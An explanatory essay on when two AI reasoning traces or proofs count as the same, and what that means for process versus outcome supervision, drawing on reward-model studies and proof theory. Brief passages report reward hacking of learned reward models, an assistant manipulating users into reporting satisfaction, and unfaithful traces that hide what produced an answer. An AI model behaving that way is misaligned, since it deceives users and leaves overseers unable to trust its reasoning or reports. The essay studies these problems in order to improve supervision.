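# When two reasoning traces count as the same, and what this means for supervising AI reasoning step by step

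## Reasoning traces and the question of sameness

A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text of intermediate steps that a large language model writes before it gives an answer. Asked for the sum of the integers from 1 to 100, a model might write four short lines about pairing off the numbers, and then the answer, 5050. On another attempt it might say the same thing in other words, multiply 100 by the average of the numbers, or use an algebraic identity. All of these work, so someone who judges only the answer can ignore the differences, but judging the steps means deciding which differences matter. That requires a criterion of sameness, a rule for which traces count as the same.

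Mathematicians were asking when two proofs are the same long before language models existed. While preparing the 1900 lecture that set out 23 open problems, David Hilbert noted a 24th, which was to find criteria for the simplicity of proofs. He wanted mathematicians to compare any two proofs of a theorem until they had either reduced one to the other or found which different premises the two relied on. Straßburger, in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, remarks that logicians still "do not even know when two proofs are the same". Dag Prawitz did propose a precise criterion at the start of the 1970s for when two derivations (proofs written in a formal system, with each step licensed by a stated rule) represent the same proof. Došen, in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*, traces the debate that followed.

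### Six traces of one sum

The sum from 1 to 100 is simple enough to check by hand and still allows most of the differences that matter.

| Trace | What the model writes | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on to 50 with 51. Each pair adds up to 101. There are 50 pairs. 50 × 101 = 5050. | A valid argument by pairing |
| 2 | Match the smallest number with the largest, the next smallest with the next largest, and so on. Every match totals 101. So whichever match we take, its total is 101. That gives 50 matches. 50 × 101 = 5050. | Trace 1 in other words, with one line restated |
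| 3 | The numbers are evenly spaced, so their average is (1 + 100)/2 = 50.5. There are 100 numbers. 100 × 50.5 = 5050. | A valid argument by averaging |
| 4 | For every k, k = [k(k+1) − (k−1)k]/2. Add this up from k = 1 to k = 100. Everything cancels except (100 × 101)/2 = 5050. | A valid argument by telescoping |
| 5 | Pair 1 with 100, 2 with 99, and so on to 50 with 51. Each pair adds up to 100. There are 50 pairs. 50 pairs of 100 make 5050. | Two errors that cancel |
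| 6 | The exact text of trace 1. | The model had recalled 5050 before it wrote anything |

The identity in Trace 4 rewrites 1 as (1×2 − 0×1)/2 and 2 as (2×3 − 1×2)/2, so the 1×2 in the first term cancels the 1×2 in the second. Each later pair of neighbouring terms cancels in the same way, so the sum telescopes.

The correct sum of each pair in trace 5 is 101, and 50 times 100 is 5000, so the first slip loses 50 and the second adds it back. Trace 6 has no slips. If anything is wrong with it, the problem is its faithfulness, the degree to which a trace reflects what actually led the model to its answer, and no reader could find that out from the text alone.

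### Judging answers and judging steps

Outcome supervision means training or checking a model by judging only its final answer, while process supervision means judging its steps. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, using a set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often human annotators found at least one wrong step. The final answer was wrong 23.5% of the time for a model that learned from final answers and 22.3% for one that learned to imitate human solutions. The methods differed more in their steps. A model rewarded directly for correct final answers had a wrong step in 12.4% of its correct solutions, compared with 3.8% for a model rewarded step by step. The rate was 5.5% when the reward came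 from a second model trained only on final-answer labels to score solutions. The size of the gap is uncertain because the annotators disagreed a good deal, and the 12.4% falls to 2.1% if only errors marked by both raters count.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found that judging steps also improves answers on harder problems. They trained two reward models, which score another model's output, one on step labels and the other on final answers. Each then chose among many candidate solutions to problems from recent school and competition exams in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The model trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time and the other 63.8%. The two had learned from different data, but a smaller, better controlled experiment also favored step labels.

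A step-level reward model, or process reward model (PRM), takes a problem and a trace divided into steps, and returns one score per step. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan et al., 2026), the inputs are a problem x and steps y₁, …, y_T, and the score for each step y_t is the probability that it is correct, given x and all the steps up to that point. An outcome reward model is the limiting case that treats the whole trace as a single step (*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, 2025).

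A PRM's score can indicate whether a step is correct, but Gadetsky and colleagues note that some researchers instead train PRMs to estimate the chance that a partial trace will go on to reach the right answer. In trace 5, the line "Each pair adds up to 100" is false and deserves a low score for correctness, but it deserves a high score as a predictor if the model still tends to end on 5050 after writing it. Which kind of score a PRM learns to give depends on whether its step labels come from human annotators or automatic estimates.

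An overseer, meaning whoever trains or checks the model, usually wants a single score for the whole trace, to rank candidates or to use as a reward in training. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, lists the mean of the step scores, their minimum, and a weighted sum that favours later steps. *SCAN* (2025) also tries using only the last step's score. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the step scores to estimate the probability that every step is correct. *The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) uses the minimum because one error is enough to invalidate a proof, although the mean did slightly better in its tests.

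This looks like a technical detail, but it already contains a decision about sameness. Suppose a PRM gives 0.95 to every line of traces 1 and 2. In trace 5 it gives 0.95 to the two sound lines and 0.10 to "each pair adds up to 100". The last line gets 0.90, since the total in it is right. (These scores are invented for illustration.) The four ways of combining them give:

| | Mean | Minimum | Last step | Product |
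|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace 1 (four steps) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.81 |
| Trace 2 (five steps) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.77 |
| Trace 5 (four steps) | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.08 |

The product scores trace 2 lower than trace 1 because trace 2 repeats itself, even though its lines are just as good. The last-step rule barely lowers the score of trace 5, even though that trace is broken. Lightman and colleagues knew that the product slightly penalizes longer solutions, but this did no harm in their setting, where the product solved 78.2% of test problems and the minimum solved 77.6%.

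Final-answer accuracy is a poor measure of the effect, though. Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, kept the candidate solutions and step scores fixed and changed only the rule for combining the scores, using either the product or the geometric mean. The geometric mean takes the n-th root of the product of n scores, which removes the direct penalty for length. With a PRM from the Qwen family and 32 candidates per question, the two rules picked different traces on 121 of 500 GSM8K questions and on 216 of 500 harder competition problems. In 107 and 149 of those cases, respectively, both traces had the right answer, so checking answers would not have revealed the difference. Zheng also replaced one candidate in each pool with a copy of another trace, minus one step. Across seven PRMs and two benchmarks, this changed the selected trace more often under the product than under the geometric mean,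 by an average of 9.6 percentage points, but the effect for the Qwen model was small and statistically uncertain.

### Too fine and too coarse

A criterion that is too fine penalizes valid solutions for being different. If an overseer uses trace 1 as the reference solution, the known correct solution against which new ones are compared, and gives marks for matching its lines, traces 3 and 4 lose marks. *Unveiling Fine-Grained Visual Traces* (2026), a benchmark of science and mathematics problems that involve images, reports that in its own scoring a correct and coherent solution can get a low score against one particular reference. It therefore supplies several references where several strategies exist, so that a trace needs to be close to only one of them. This works only for strategies that somebody has thought of in advance. Lightman and colleagues avoided the problem at an earlier stage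 by withholding reference solutions from the people who labelled their steps. The problem is more serious when the score is a training reward, because a model that loses reward for telescoping may learn to stop doing it.

A criterion that is too coarse lets trace 5 through. It is unclear how often this happens in practice. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) examined 996 traces with correct answers to mathematics problems and found that 66 of them (6.6%) had process scores of 3 or below, which it treats as a sign of lucky guesses. But its rubric for human graders awards up to seven of ten points for covering the standard steps of an annotated solution. If the low scores rest on the same kind of coverage, some of those 66 traces may be sound solutions that take an unusual route, in which case the study's own criterion would be too fine.

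*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found hardly any correct answers with invalid reasoning on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 competition problems. The paper attributes this to the large number of possible answers, which makes a wrong argument unlikely to produce the right one. When models instead had to say which of two responses was better, a task where a guess is right half the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique in 26% of cases, and one smaller model did so in 44%. The harm from a coarse criterion therefore seems to depend heavily on how easy it is to get the right answer by accident. A model can also get the sum from 1 to 100 right without valid reasoning, because 5050 is a famous answer.

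### Equivalence relations and the two trivial criteria

Logicians usually require a criterion of sameness to be an equivalence relation. This means that every trace is the same as itself (reflexivity), that if trace A is the same as trace B, then B is the same as A (symmetry), and that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C (transitivity). Such a relation sorts traces into classes, with each trace in exactly one class, so an overseer can count the classes or treat all members of a class the same way.

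Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025) apply this idea to language models in *Mitigating Strategy-Selection Bias in Reasoning for More Effective Test-Time Scaling*. They treat two correct solutions to a problem as equivalent if they have the same meaning, and they call each equivalence class a strategy. When they sampled 500 solutions per problem from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, one strategy dominated on every problem they looked at, often with more than twice as many solutions as all the others combined. Their definition leaves open what "the same meaning" is, and they offer two versions. The coarse version groups solutions by general approach, such as algebraic or geometric, while the fine version compares individual steps and allows small differences within a tolerance.

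A criterion that counts two traces as the same when they are close enough is not in general an equivalence relation, even if it seems sensible for any single pair, because it need not be transitive. If someone makes fifty small changes to a trace, one line at a time, each version is close enough to the one before it, but the last may have little in common with the first.

The same worry applies when another language model compares the traces, and the wording of its instructions matters too. *Distributional Clarity* (2026) tells the judging model to check whether two correct solutions share key theorems, formulas or logical strategy, and to ignore variable names, order of calculation and verbosity. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) uses a stricter prompt, under which solutions with a shared approach still count as different if they differ in intermediate steps that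 are crucial to the result. Traces 1 and 2 should count as the same under both prompts. Traces 1 and 3 are harder to classify. Half of 101 is 50.5, so pairing and averaging could be seen as a single strategy with the factor of two in a different place. A judge might accept that argument under the first prompt and reject it under the second.

Two criteria avoid these difficulties because they are trivial. Traces could count as the same if they reach the same conclusion, or only if they have the same text. Both criteria are equivalence relations, but Straßburger mentions them only to set them aside, adding that Hilbert had already ruled them out. Došen's reason for rejecting the first is that if any two derivations with the same assumptions and conclusion were the same proof, no theorem could have two proofs, and there would be nothing to study.

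For the sum, the "same conclusion" criterion puts all six traces in one class, including the broken one. The "same text" criterion makes five classes, separating traces 1 and 2 because their wording differs and grouping trace 1 with trace 6. It is stricter than usual practice even for ordinary proofs. *This proof which is not one* (2025) says that mathematicians would probably accept a proof reprinted in new notation as the same proof, while historians may object, most famously when someone rewrites Greek geometry as algebra.

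Traces with the same text also have the same conclusion, so a criterion based only on the text must either match one of these two or fall between them. No such criterion can distinguish trace 1 from trace 6.

### Five views of sameness

The answer-only view applies the coarse trivial criterion to supervision, so traces count as the same if they have the same final answer. Under the normal-form view, two proofs are the same if they simplify to the same form once fixed rewriting rules have removed every detour, which is a part that builds something only to take it apart again. Under the dependence view, two traces are the same if their steps use the same steps and assumptions, whatever order the traces present them in. The main-idea view groups traces by the central insight that makes them work, such as pairing or telescoping. The computation view compares the processes inside the model that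 produced the answers rather than the text, and is the only one of the five that can separate trace 6 from trace 1.

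## The view that only the answer matters

An overseer who can check final answers reliably can reward every trace that ends in 5050 and penalize every other trace, without comparing traces with one another. Traces 1 to 4 then earn the same reward, whether or not a judge would count pairing and averaging as the same reasoning. Nobody has to write reference solutions or decide where one step ends and the next begins. The labels also take little writing. Uesato and colleagues put a final answer at 1 to 4 tokens (words or pieces of words) per question, compared with hundreds for a written solution.

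A defender of the answer-only view has a good reply to the objection based on Trace 5. Training uses thousands of problems, and a faulty method has to keep producing right answers to keep earning rewards. If the mistake about the pairs carries over to the sum from 1 to 200, it gives 20,000 instead of 20,100, so the second slip would have to add 100, not 50, to correct the total. Errors that cancel on one problem will rarely cancel on the next, so rewarding right answers should favour sound steps without anyone checking them.

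### Training on answers alone

DeepSeek trained a reasoning model called R1-Zero in this way, as described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The reward depended on whether the final answer was right and whether the model had put its reasoning between the required tags. During training, average accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The result shows that a model can learn to solve hard problems without anyone judging its steps. DeepSeek chose not to guide the steps because it hypothesized that human patterns of reasoning might keep the model from finding better ones.

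The training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples a group of traces for each question, 16 in this case, and compares their rewards. Each trace's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes traces with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. All the steps in a trace share its advantage, but *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* proves that under mild assumptions this is equivalent to a form of step-level credit. When several traces in a group open with the same text, that opening in effect earns the average reward of the traces that continue from it. The text has to match exactly, so traces 1 and 2 share no credit for their openings.

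DeepSeek used no learned reward models for R1-Zero's reasoning tasks because it had found them open to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well without doing the task better. Retraining the reward model to keep up also takes a lot of computing power. These objections apply to models that score whole answers as well as those that score steps. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which summarizes the R1 report, lists two further reasons specific to steps. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a fine-grained step and hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. Traces 1 and 2 show the first difficulty, since they give the same argument in four steps and in five. *Stop Summation* (2025), which proposes its own way of using PRMs in training, also concedes that successful uses were still rare.

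DeepSeek later moved away from an answer-only reward, however, because R1-Zero's traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the target language, even though this slightly lowered performance. Two traces with the same correct answer could then earn different rewards.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) report a longer list of failures with step rewards in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*. They trained three small Qwen models on two sets of synthetic problems, one of linear equations and one of logical inference. In about half of the problems, the premises do not settle the question, and the model should recognize this. They split traces into steps by sentence, by line and by explicit tags. They scored the steps with another language model, with rules that matched intermediate values, and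 with heuristics based on the model's uncertainty. They also tried both separating and mixing the rewards for steps and answers. None of this gave a useful learning signal for any model on either dataset, and a plausible reward for the equations looked quite different from one for the logic problems. The paper gives no scores for these attempts, so it is hard to know how close any of them came to working.

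The same experiments also count against the answer-only view. On the equations, GRPO with rewards for outcomes alone left all three models at 50% accuracy, the score of a model that always replies "Unknown". This is partly because when every trace in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. Adding a known correct trace to every group raised accuracy to between 61% and 99%, depending on the model. But this gives special status to one particular route, which the answer-only view was meant to make unnecessary.

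### How much harder is it to learn from outcomes?

Training on answers alone could work but need far more examples than training on step labels. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved a limit on how many more it needs. They consider a fixed collection of recorded traces, each with H steps. Under process supervision, every step comes with its own reward, while under outcome supervision the learner sees only the total reward for each trace. Their method finds step rewards that add up to the observed totals as closely as possible, then trains a new model as if these estimates were real step labels.

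Mistakes in the estimates can cancel out. The learner might overrate an early step, underrate a later one and still match the totals in the data, but then be wrong when the new model combines steps differently. How large these errors can get depends on coverage, meaning how well the recorded traces represent what the new model will do. Suppose a task has 20 steps with two options each, the options in the recorded traces were picked by coin flip, and the new model always takes the first option. Each choice the new model makes is then twice as common in its traces as in the data, but its full sequence of 20 choices is 2²⁰ (about a million) times as common.

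A guarantee that depends on the coverage of whole traces can therefore get exponentially worse with length. Jia and colleagues proved that the coverage of single steps is enough. With high probability, the error in estimating how well a new model performs is at most a constant times

√(H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / n)

where C is the coverage figure for single steps (2 in the example), |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, δ is the accepted probability of failure and n is the number of traces. The proof relies on different paths passing through the same intermediate state. If the estimates before a frequently visited state varied too much in their errors, the totals of some paths through it would come out wrong, and the data would reveal this.

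"Not much harder" thus has the technical meaning that the extra data needed is at most polynomial in the number of steps. If H doubles and C stays the same, the bound requires eight times as many traces to keep the error fixed. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) calculates that step labels reduce the number of examples a learner needs by a factor of about 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100 steps, and treats this as compatible with the theorem. An overseer who pays for each example might well consider learning without step labels much harder.

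The theorem also rests on assumptions that fit language models badly. In a language model the state is usually the whole text so far, so two different openings never lead to the same state. When discussing one common training method, Jia and colleagues acknowledge that step-level coverage in this case essentially reduces to coverage of whole traces. In the example, C would go from 2 to about a million. To get the benefit back, someone would have to treat different openings as equivalent, for instance by ruling that pairing and averaging leave the same multiplication to do. Such a rule is a criterion for when partial traces count as the same, which the answer-only view was meant to avoid.

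Another assumption is that the outcome is the sum of the step rewards. If each sound line earns a quarter of a point, trace 1 scores 1 and trace 5 scores 0.5, because two of its four lines are false. A learner could use totals like these to find the bad lines, but a final-answer check gives both traces the same score. The theorem still applies if only the answer is rewarded, but then it concerns only how well a model learns to get answers right. The theorem also covers only recorded data, whereas R1-Zero learned from traces it produced during training.

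### Correct answers with invalid traces

Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, measured how reliably a correct answer indicates valid steps. They used iGSM, which generates artificial word problems, such as how many organs there are in a salt marsh, given facts about its manatees. The generator records which quantities each quantity depends on, so a program can check every step. A trace is valid if it defines every quantity before using it, computes each one from exactly the quantities it depends on, makes no arithmetic errors and ends with the quantity in the question. The researchers trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. The main model was trained only on valid traces. They tested it on 4,096 new problems at each level of difficulty.

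| Operations in the problem | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 | 256 | 750 |
| The same, as a share of correct answers | 0.5% | 7.5% | 31.6% |
| Invalid traces that pass every check not requiring the problem | 19 | 200 | 384 |

A right answer was excellent evidence of a valid trace on problems at the training level, but much weaker evidence on harder ones. About half of the 750 invalid traces on the hardest problems would have looked fine to someone who read only the trace. Their arithmetic was right and they defined every quantity, but almost all had a step that used the wrong quantities for the problem. Most of the other invalid traces were so malformed that the checker could not parse them.

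The 31.6% may overstate the problem. iGSM keeps only remainders after division by 23, so there are 23 possible answers, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. This makes lucky answers more likely than in ordinary mathematics. The checker is also strict. In the paper's main example, the problem states that each manatee has as many salivary glands as each marsh has manatees. A trace that uses the second number in place of the first fails the check, even though substituting equals for equals is sound reasoning. Some of the 377 traces that failed for using the wrong inputs may therefore be valid by ordinary standards, in which case this criterion is too fine.

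The researchers also trained models on traces in which the contents of the opening sentences were in random order. With the first 30% of sentences scrambled, the model solved 74.9% of 15-operation problems, although none of its traces passed the check. A model that had learned to answer without any trace solved 24.7%. With 10% scrambled, accuracy was about as good as with clean traces, even at 23 operations (60.1% against 58.0%). So a trace can help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it, and rewarding right answers does not necessarily select for valid traces. But heavier scrambling ruined accuracy on long problems, which suggests that usefulness and validity are still connected.

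Puduppully and colleagues caution against extrapolating from such small models to the most capable ones, and they did not test faithfulness. Their models also learned by imitating traces, so the experiment does not show how the models would have turned out if they had been rewarded for their answers.

For that, there is an older comparison from 2022, in which Uesato and colleagues studied much larger models, including one that did learn from final answers. Even their best model got 12.7% of grade-school problems wrong, so the study is now mainly of historical interest. The 12.4% rate of flawed traces mentioned earlier was for solutions that a reward model had selected. Without that selection, annotators found a wrong step in 19.8% of correct solutions from the answer-trained model, compared with 11.4% for a model that imitated human solutions. The ranges that reflect disagreement between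 annotators are wide and overlap (7.9% to 31.7%, and 4.8% to 18.0%).

Some of these errors may be matters of wording. In one example, a man goes out three times a day and changes his face mask twice each time. The model correctly calculates 6 masks a day and 12 in two days, but writes that he "goes out 6 face masks every day". Uesato and colleagues class the trace as incorrect, but an overseer who cared only about the calculation might accept it.

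Their study also contains evidence for the answer-only view. The predictions of a reward model trained only on final-answer labels matched human step labels 85% of the time, but matched the answer labels themselves only 77% of the time. They suspect that recognizing sound steps was easier than working out the answer. But they warn that the result may not hold outside mathematics, where bad behaviour can lead to highly rated outcomes, as when an assistant manipulates users into reporting that they are satisfied.

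### Where checking the answer is enough

Suppose a model samples all six traces of the sum from 1 to 100, plus a seventh in which each pair adds up to 100 and the 50 pairs make 5000. If the reward is 1 for 5050 and 0 for any other answer, GRPO gives each of the first six an advantage of about +0.41 and the seventh −2.45. Training then makes trace 5 more likely and the seventh less likely, even though trace 5 contains two errors and the seventh contains one. Without the seventh trace, all the rewards are equal, so every advantage is 0 and the group provides no training signal.

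*The Critical Horizon* (2026) points out that a learner under outcome supervision can tell whether a step is valid only from its effect on outcomes. The two slips in trace 5 cancel out on this problem, so checking the answer again will never expose them. Testing on other problems might, if the slips don't cancel there.

Someone who only needs the total can accept any of the six traces, and a company that wants a model to get checkable answers right can reasonably reward correct answers and ignore the reasoning. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback when there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate outcomes. Checking numerical answers to new problems often comes close to that standard, but checking yes-or-no answers usually does not, because guesses are right too often.

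The view is a poor fit when somebody will use the steps. A student who learns the method in trace 5 learns something false, and will probably get the next sum wrong. The view also fits poorly when an overseer reads traces for signs of trouble, or wants to know whether a model's method will work on harder problems. In the iGSM experiment, right answers became less informative about the steps as problems grew longer than those in training, and an overseer has most reason to look at the steps when problems are unfamiliar.

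## The view that two proofs are the same if they simplify to the same form

Some steps in a reasoning trace add nothing to the argument. In trace 2, for example, the line "So whichever match we take, its total is 101" repeats the line before it. On the normal-form view, two proofs are the same if fixed rules simplify them to the same form. The rules work on derivations, so someone first has to translate each trace into a formal system. The translation should remove differences of wording, and the rules then remove unnecessary steps.

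### Natural deduction and detours

Gerhard Gentzen designed natural deduction in the 1930s as a formal system close to the way mathematicians actually reason. It has introduction rules for proving a statement that contains a given logical word, and elimination rules for using such a statement. The word "and" has one introduction rule and two elimination rules:

- from A and B taken separately, conclude "A and B";
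- from "A and B", conclude A;
- from "A and B", conclude B.

If we can derive B from the assumption A, the introduction rule lets us conclude "if A then B", which no longer depends on that assumption. The elimination rule lets us conclude B from "if A then B" and A.

Suppose someone has a derivation a of A and a derivation b of B, joins them to derive "A and B", and then extracts A. This is a detour, because a had already proved A. Schroeder-Heister (2022), in *Axiomatic Thinking, Identity of Proofs*, compares it to adding a number and immediately subtracting it again. If I stands for the introduction rule and E₁ and E₂ for the two elimination rules, the simplifications (called reductions) are

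E₁(I(a, b)) = a and E₂(I(a, b)) = b.

A proof takes a detour through "if … then" when it derives B from the assumption A, concludes "if A then B", and then combines this with a derivation of A to get B. Simplification removes the detour by replacing each use of the assumption with a copy of the derivation of A.

Normalization repeats such reductions until no detour is left. One reduction can expose another detour:

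1. Assume "A and B", extract A, and conclude "if A and B, then A". Apply this to I(a, b).
2. Removing the "if … then" detour puts I(a, b) in place of the assumption, which leaves E₁(I(a, b)).
3. Removing the "and" detour leaves a.

In intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false, the order of the reductions makes no difference. Scherer (2016), in *Deciding equivalence with sums and the empty type*, states that in the whole propositional part of this logic, reducing a proof always stops, and always at the same normal form.

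Derivations in this system also match programs, rule by rule. Logicians call this the Curry–Howard correspondence.

| Logic | Programming |
|---|---|
| Derivation of "A and B" | Pair (a, b) |
| Extracting A or B | fst or snd, which return the first or second member of a pair |
| Derivation of "if A then B" | Function that turns an A into a B |
| Using "if A then B" on A | Calling the function |
| Removing a detour | Running one step of the program |

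The program fst(a, b) builds a pair and takes out its first member, so it reduces to a, just as E₁(I(a, b)) does. The three-step example defines a function that returns the first member of any pair and then calls it on (a, b). For reasons unrelated to proofs, logicians had worked out when two such programs are equal. Došen takes the agreement between their answer and the criterion for proofs as a sign that the criterion describes a real structure.

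### Proofs that stay different

A useful criterion must also distinguish between some proofs. Either elimination rule derives p from "p and p". Neither derivation contains a detour, so both are already in normal form, and they count as different proofs because they use different rules. The distinction matters because the matching programs, fst and snd, return 3 and 7 respectively when given the pair (3, 7).

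The statement "if (if p then p), then (if p then p)" has infinitely many proofs. Each proof assumes "if p then p" and p. The first assumption can be applied to p any number of times, including zero, and the result is always p. Tranchini writes out the first three proofs in *Harmony and Paradox*. The matching programs take a function f and a value x and return x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on.

A more aggressive rule would simplify these as well, since each use of "if p then p" only leads from p back to p. Whenever a derivation reaches a statement that it has already proved, the rule cuts out everything in between. Schroeder-Heister shows that this rule leads back to the trivial criterion on which only the conclusion matters. The example uses two proofs that there are infinitely many primes, Euclid's, which uses only facts about whole numbers, and Euler's, which uses calculus. If P is the statement,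 we can join the two proofs into a proof of "P and P" and then extract P. The rule lets us cut this combined proof back to Euclid's proof or to Euler's, so both are the same as the combined proof and therefore the same as each other. The argument works for any two proofs of any statement.

The standard reductions avoid this because they depend on which elimination rule the last step uses. The proof reduces to Euclid's if the rule is E₁ and to Euler's if it is E₂. Schroeder-Heister concludes that the rule's label is part of the proof, and that a step is redundant only when an introduction is followed by its matching elimination. Language models rarely supply such labels, so a trace that gives both proofs and ends with "so there are infinitely many primes" doesn't determine which proof the last line relies on.

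*What are acceptable reductions?* (2023) discusses a reduction proposed by Jan Ekman, which Schroeder-Heister and Tranchini had rejected because it makes all proofs of a statement the same. The paper reports Neil Tennant's objection to this kind of argument, which is that too little is known about identity of proofs to use it as a test for other ideas. His objection is a fair defence of using reductions for other purposes, but it doesn't help anyone who wants to use them to tell proofs apart.

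### Prawitz's conjecture

In 1971 Prawitz put the criterion in one sentence: "Two derivations represent the same proof if and only if they are equivalent." Derivations are equivalent if a chain of reductions connects them, where each link may run forwards or backwards. Prawitz credited the idea to Per Martin-Löf. Došen compares it to Church's thesis, which identifies the informal idea of a computable function with a formal definition. Neither claim is open to formal proof, because one side of it is informal. (Logicians also use the name "Prawitz's conjecture" for a different claim, about when a proof is valid. *Prawitz's Conjecture is False; So What?* (2023) discusses results that refute that one, and they leave the claim about identity untouched.)

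One direction of the conjecture is that equivalent derivations always represent the same proof. Tranchini defends this by treating derivations as descriptions of proofs. The derivation E₁(I(a, b)) describes the first proof in a cumbersome way, as "the first member of the pair made of this proof and that one". Similarly, (2 × 1) + 2 and 4 describe the same number.

Prawitz found it harder to support the converse, that derivations representing the same proof are always equivalent under the reductions.

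How much they catch depends on whether we also include expansions, which take a statement apart and put it back together. If d is a derivation of "A and B", the expansion is

d = I(E₁(d), E₂(d)).

Trace 2 needs a rule of this kind. It shows that every match totals 101, applies this to an arbitrary match, and then generalizes again. The last two steps take the general claim apart and rebuild it, which is the reverse of an ordinary detour, and the basic reductions don't remove them. The formal versions of traces 1 and 2 may therefore remain different if expansions don't count. According to *What is the meaning of proofs?* (2023), Prawitz did not clearly decide whether they should, but thought it unlikely that any interesting property of proofs depends on an expansion. That is a good reason for an overseer who wants to ignore padding to count expansions.

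### The argument from maximality

Suppose two derivations represent the same proof, but the reductions and expansions do not make them equivalent. The natural fix is to add the missing identity to the list. But a list can be maximal, meaning that any new identity would make all derivations with the same assumptions and conclusion equal, so no statement would have more than one proof. The list is therefore already complete if its identities are correct, it is maximal, and some statement really has two proofs.

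A short calculation shows how the collapse happens. Suppose we decide that the two ways of getting p from "p and p" are the same after all. Then for any two proofs a and b of any statement,

a = fst(a, b) = snd(a, b) = b.

Treating "apply it once" and "apply it twice" as the same is just as bad, because it would make f(x) equal to f(f(x)) for every f and x. If f swaps the members of a pair and x is (a, b), then (b, a) = (a, b), and comparing the first members gives b = a.

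Logicians have established maximality for one fragment of propositional logic after another:

| Fragment | Status |
|---|---|
| "And" alone, or "or" alone | Proved by 2003 |
| "And" with "or", without the distributive law or constants for truth and falsity | Proved by 2003 |
| "If … then", alone or with "and" | Proved by 2003 |
| All of intuitionistic propositional logic | Open in 2003; follows from Scherer's theorem |

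*The Maximality of the Typed Lambda Calculus and of Cartesian Closed Categories*, by Došen and Petrić, gave a new proof of maximality for "if … then" with "and", which Richard Statman and Alex Simpson had proved earlier. Došen's 2003 survey listed maximality for the full system as an open problem. Scherer then proved that, for any two non-equivalent derivations in the full system, one can choose concrete types for the letters and build a surrounding program that returns "true" with one derivation inside it and "false" with the other. Maximality follows, because if we declare the two derivations equal, then true = false. The program "if true then a, else b" gives a, and "if false then a, else b" gives b, so a = b for any a and b.

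The argument has limits. As *Bicartesian Coherence Revisited* (2007) spells out, a new identity has to hold whatever statements replace the letters, which is why the swap example could replace p by a pair. Someone who merges only two particular derivations, without generalizing, avoids the collapse but no longer has a formal criterion. Schroeder-Heister adds that some other list of identities might be maximal too. The argument also assumes that the existing identities are correct, which critics of the view dispute.

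### The collapse in classical logic

Even in intuitionistic logic, the full list of identities makes all derivations of the same conclusion from contradictory assumptions equal. So there is at most one way to derive a contradiction from A, a result Došen traces to André Joyal. Since "not A" means "if A, then a contradiction", a negative statement has at most one proof. If this carries over to arithmetic, all proofs that the square root of 2 is not rational count as the same proof.

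Under this view, a negative statement has at most one proof, and classical logic extends this limit to every statement. It treats A and "not not A" as interchangeable, and "not not A" is a negative statement. If we can pass from A to "not not A" and back without losing anything, then A also has at most one proof.

Yves Lafont's example reaches the same result by removing lemmas. It uses sequent calculus, another of Gentzen's systems. In the classical version, a derivation can end in a list of conclusions, at least one of which holds. The rule for using a lemma is called cut.

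1. Start with two derivations of B from A, called f and g. They could be the pairing and averaging arguments. Choose any unrelated statement C, such as "it is Tuesday".
2. Since f proves B, it also proves the weaker list "B, C".
3. Since g proves B from A, it also proves B from A together with C, which it ignores.
4. Use C as a lemma to join the two. Either B holds, or C holds, and in that case g proves B. Call the result h.
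5. Now remove the lemma. Neither side really used C, so we can keep f and throw g away, or keep g and throw f away.

If removing a lemma leaves the proof the same, then f = h and h = g, so f = g. Intuitionistic natural deduction avoids equating f and g in this way, because a derivation of "B or C" records that it came from B, so the argument by cases reduces only to f.

One response is to blame the move to sequent calculus. In *Proof Identity*, a reply to the logician Alessio Guglielmi, Cohen (2005) points out that Prawitz made the conjecture only for natural deduction. Georg Kreisel had warned in the same 1971 volume that removing cuts in different orders might give different results. But the problem with negative statements doesn't depend on sequent calculus, and Došen says Prawitz meant the conjecture to cover classical logic too.

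Došen considers several ways out and finds none attractive. Keeping f = h and rejecting h = g would be arbitrary. Dropping the special treatment of contradictions looks like a desperate measure. Classical proofs can be translated into a weaker logic where distinctions survive, but classical logic then has no theory of proofs of its own. The last option is to accept the collapse, on the grounds that classical logic is about truth and intuitionistic logic is about proof. That would not help an overseer, since mathematicians, and the models that learn from them, reason classically all the time. Straßburger notes that no definition of proof identity for classical logic is widely accepted.

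### What gets lost with a detour

Solomon Feferman's objection applies even where nothing collapses. Suppose a derivation proves that every x has some property and then applies that result to one case, t. Normalization removes the general statement and leaves a direct proof about t. Feferman held that these are different proofs, because we learn more from the first.

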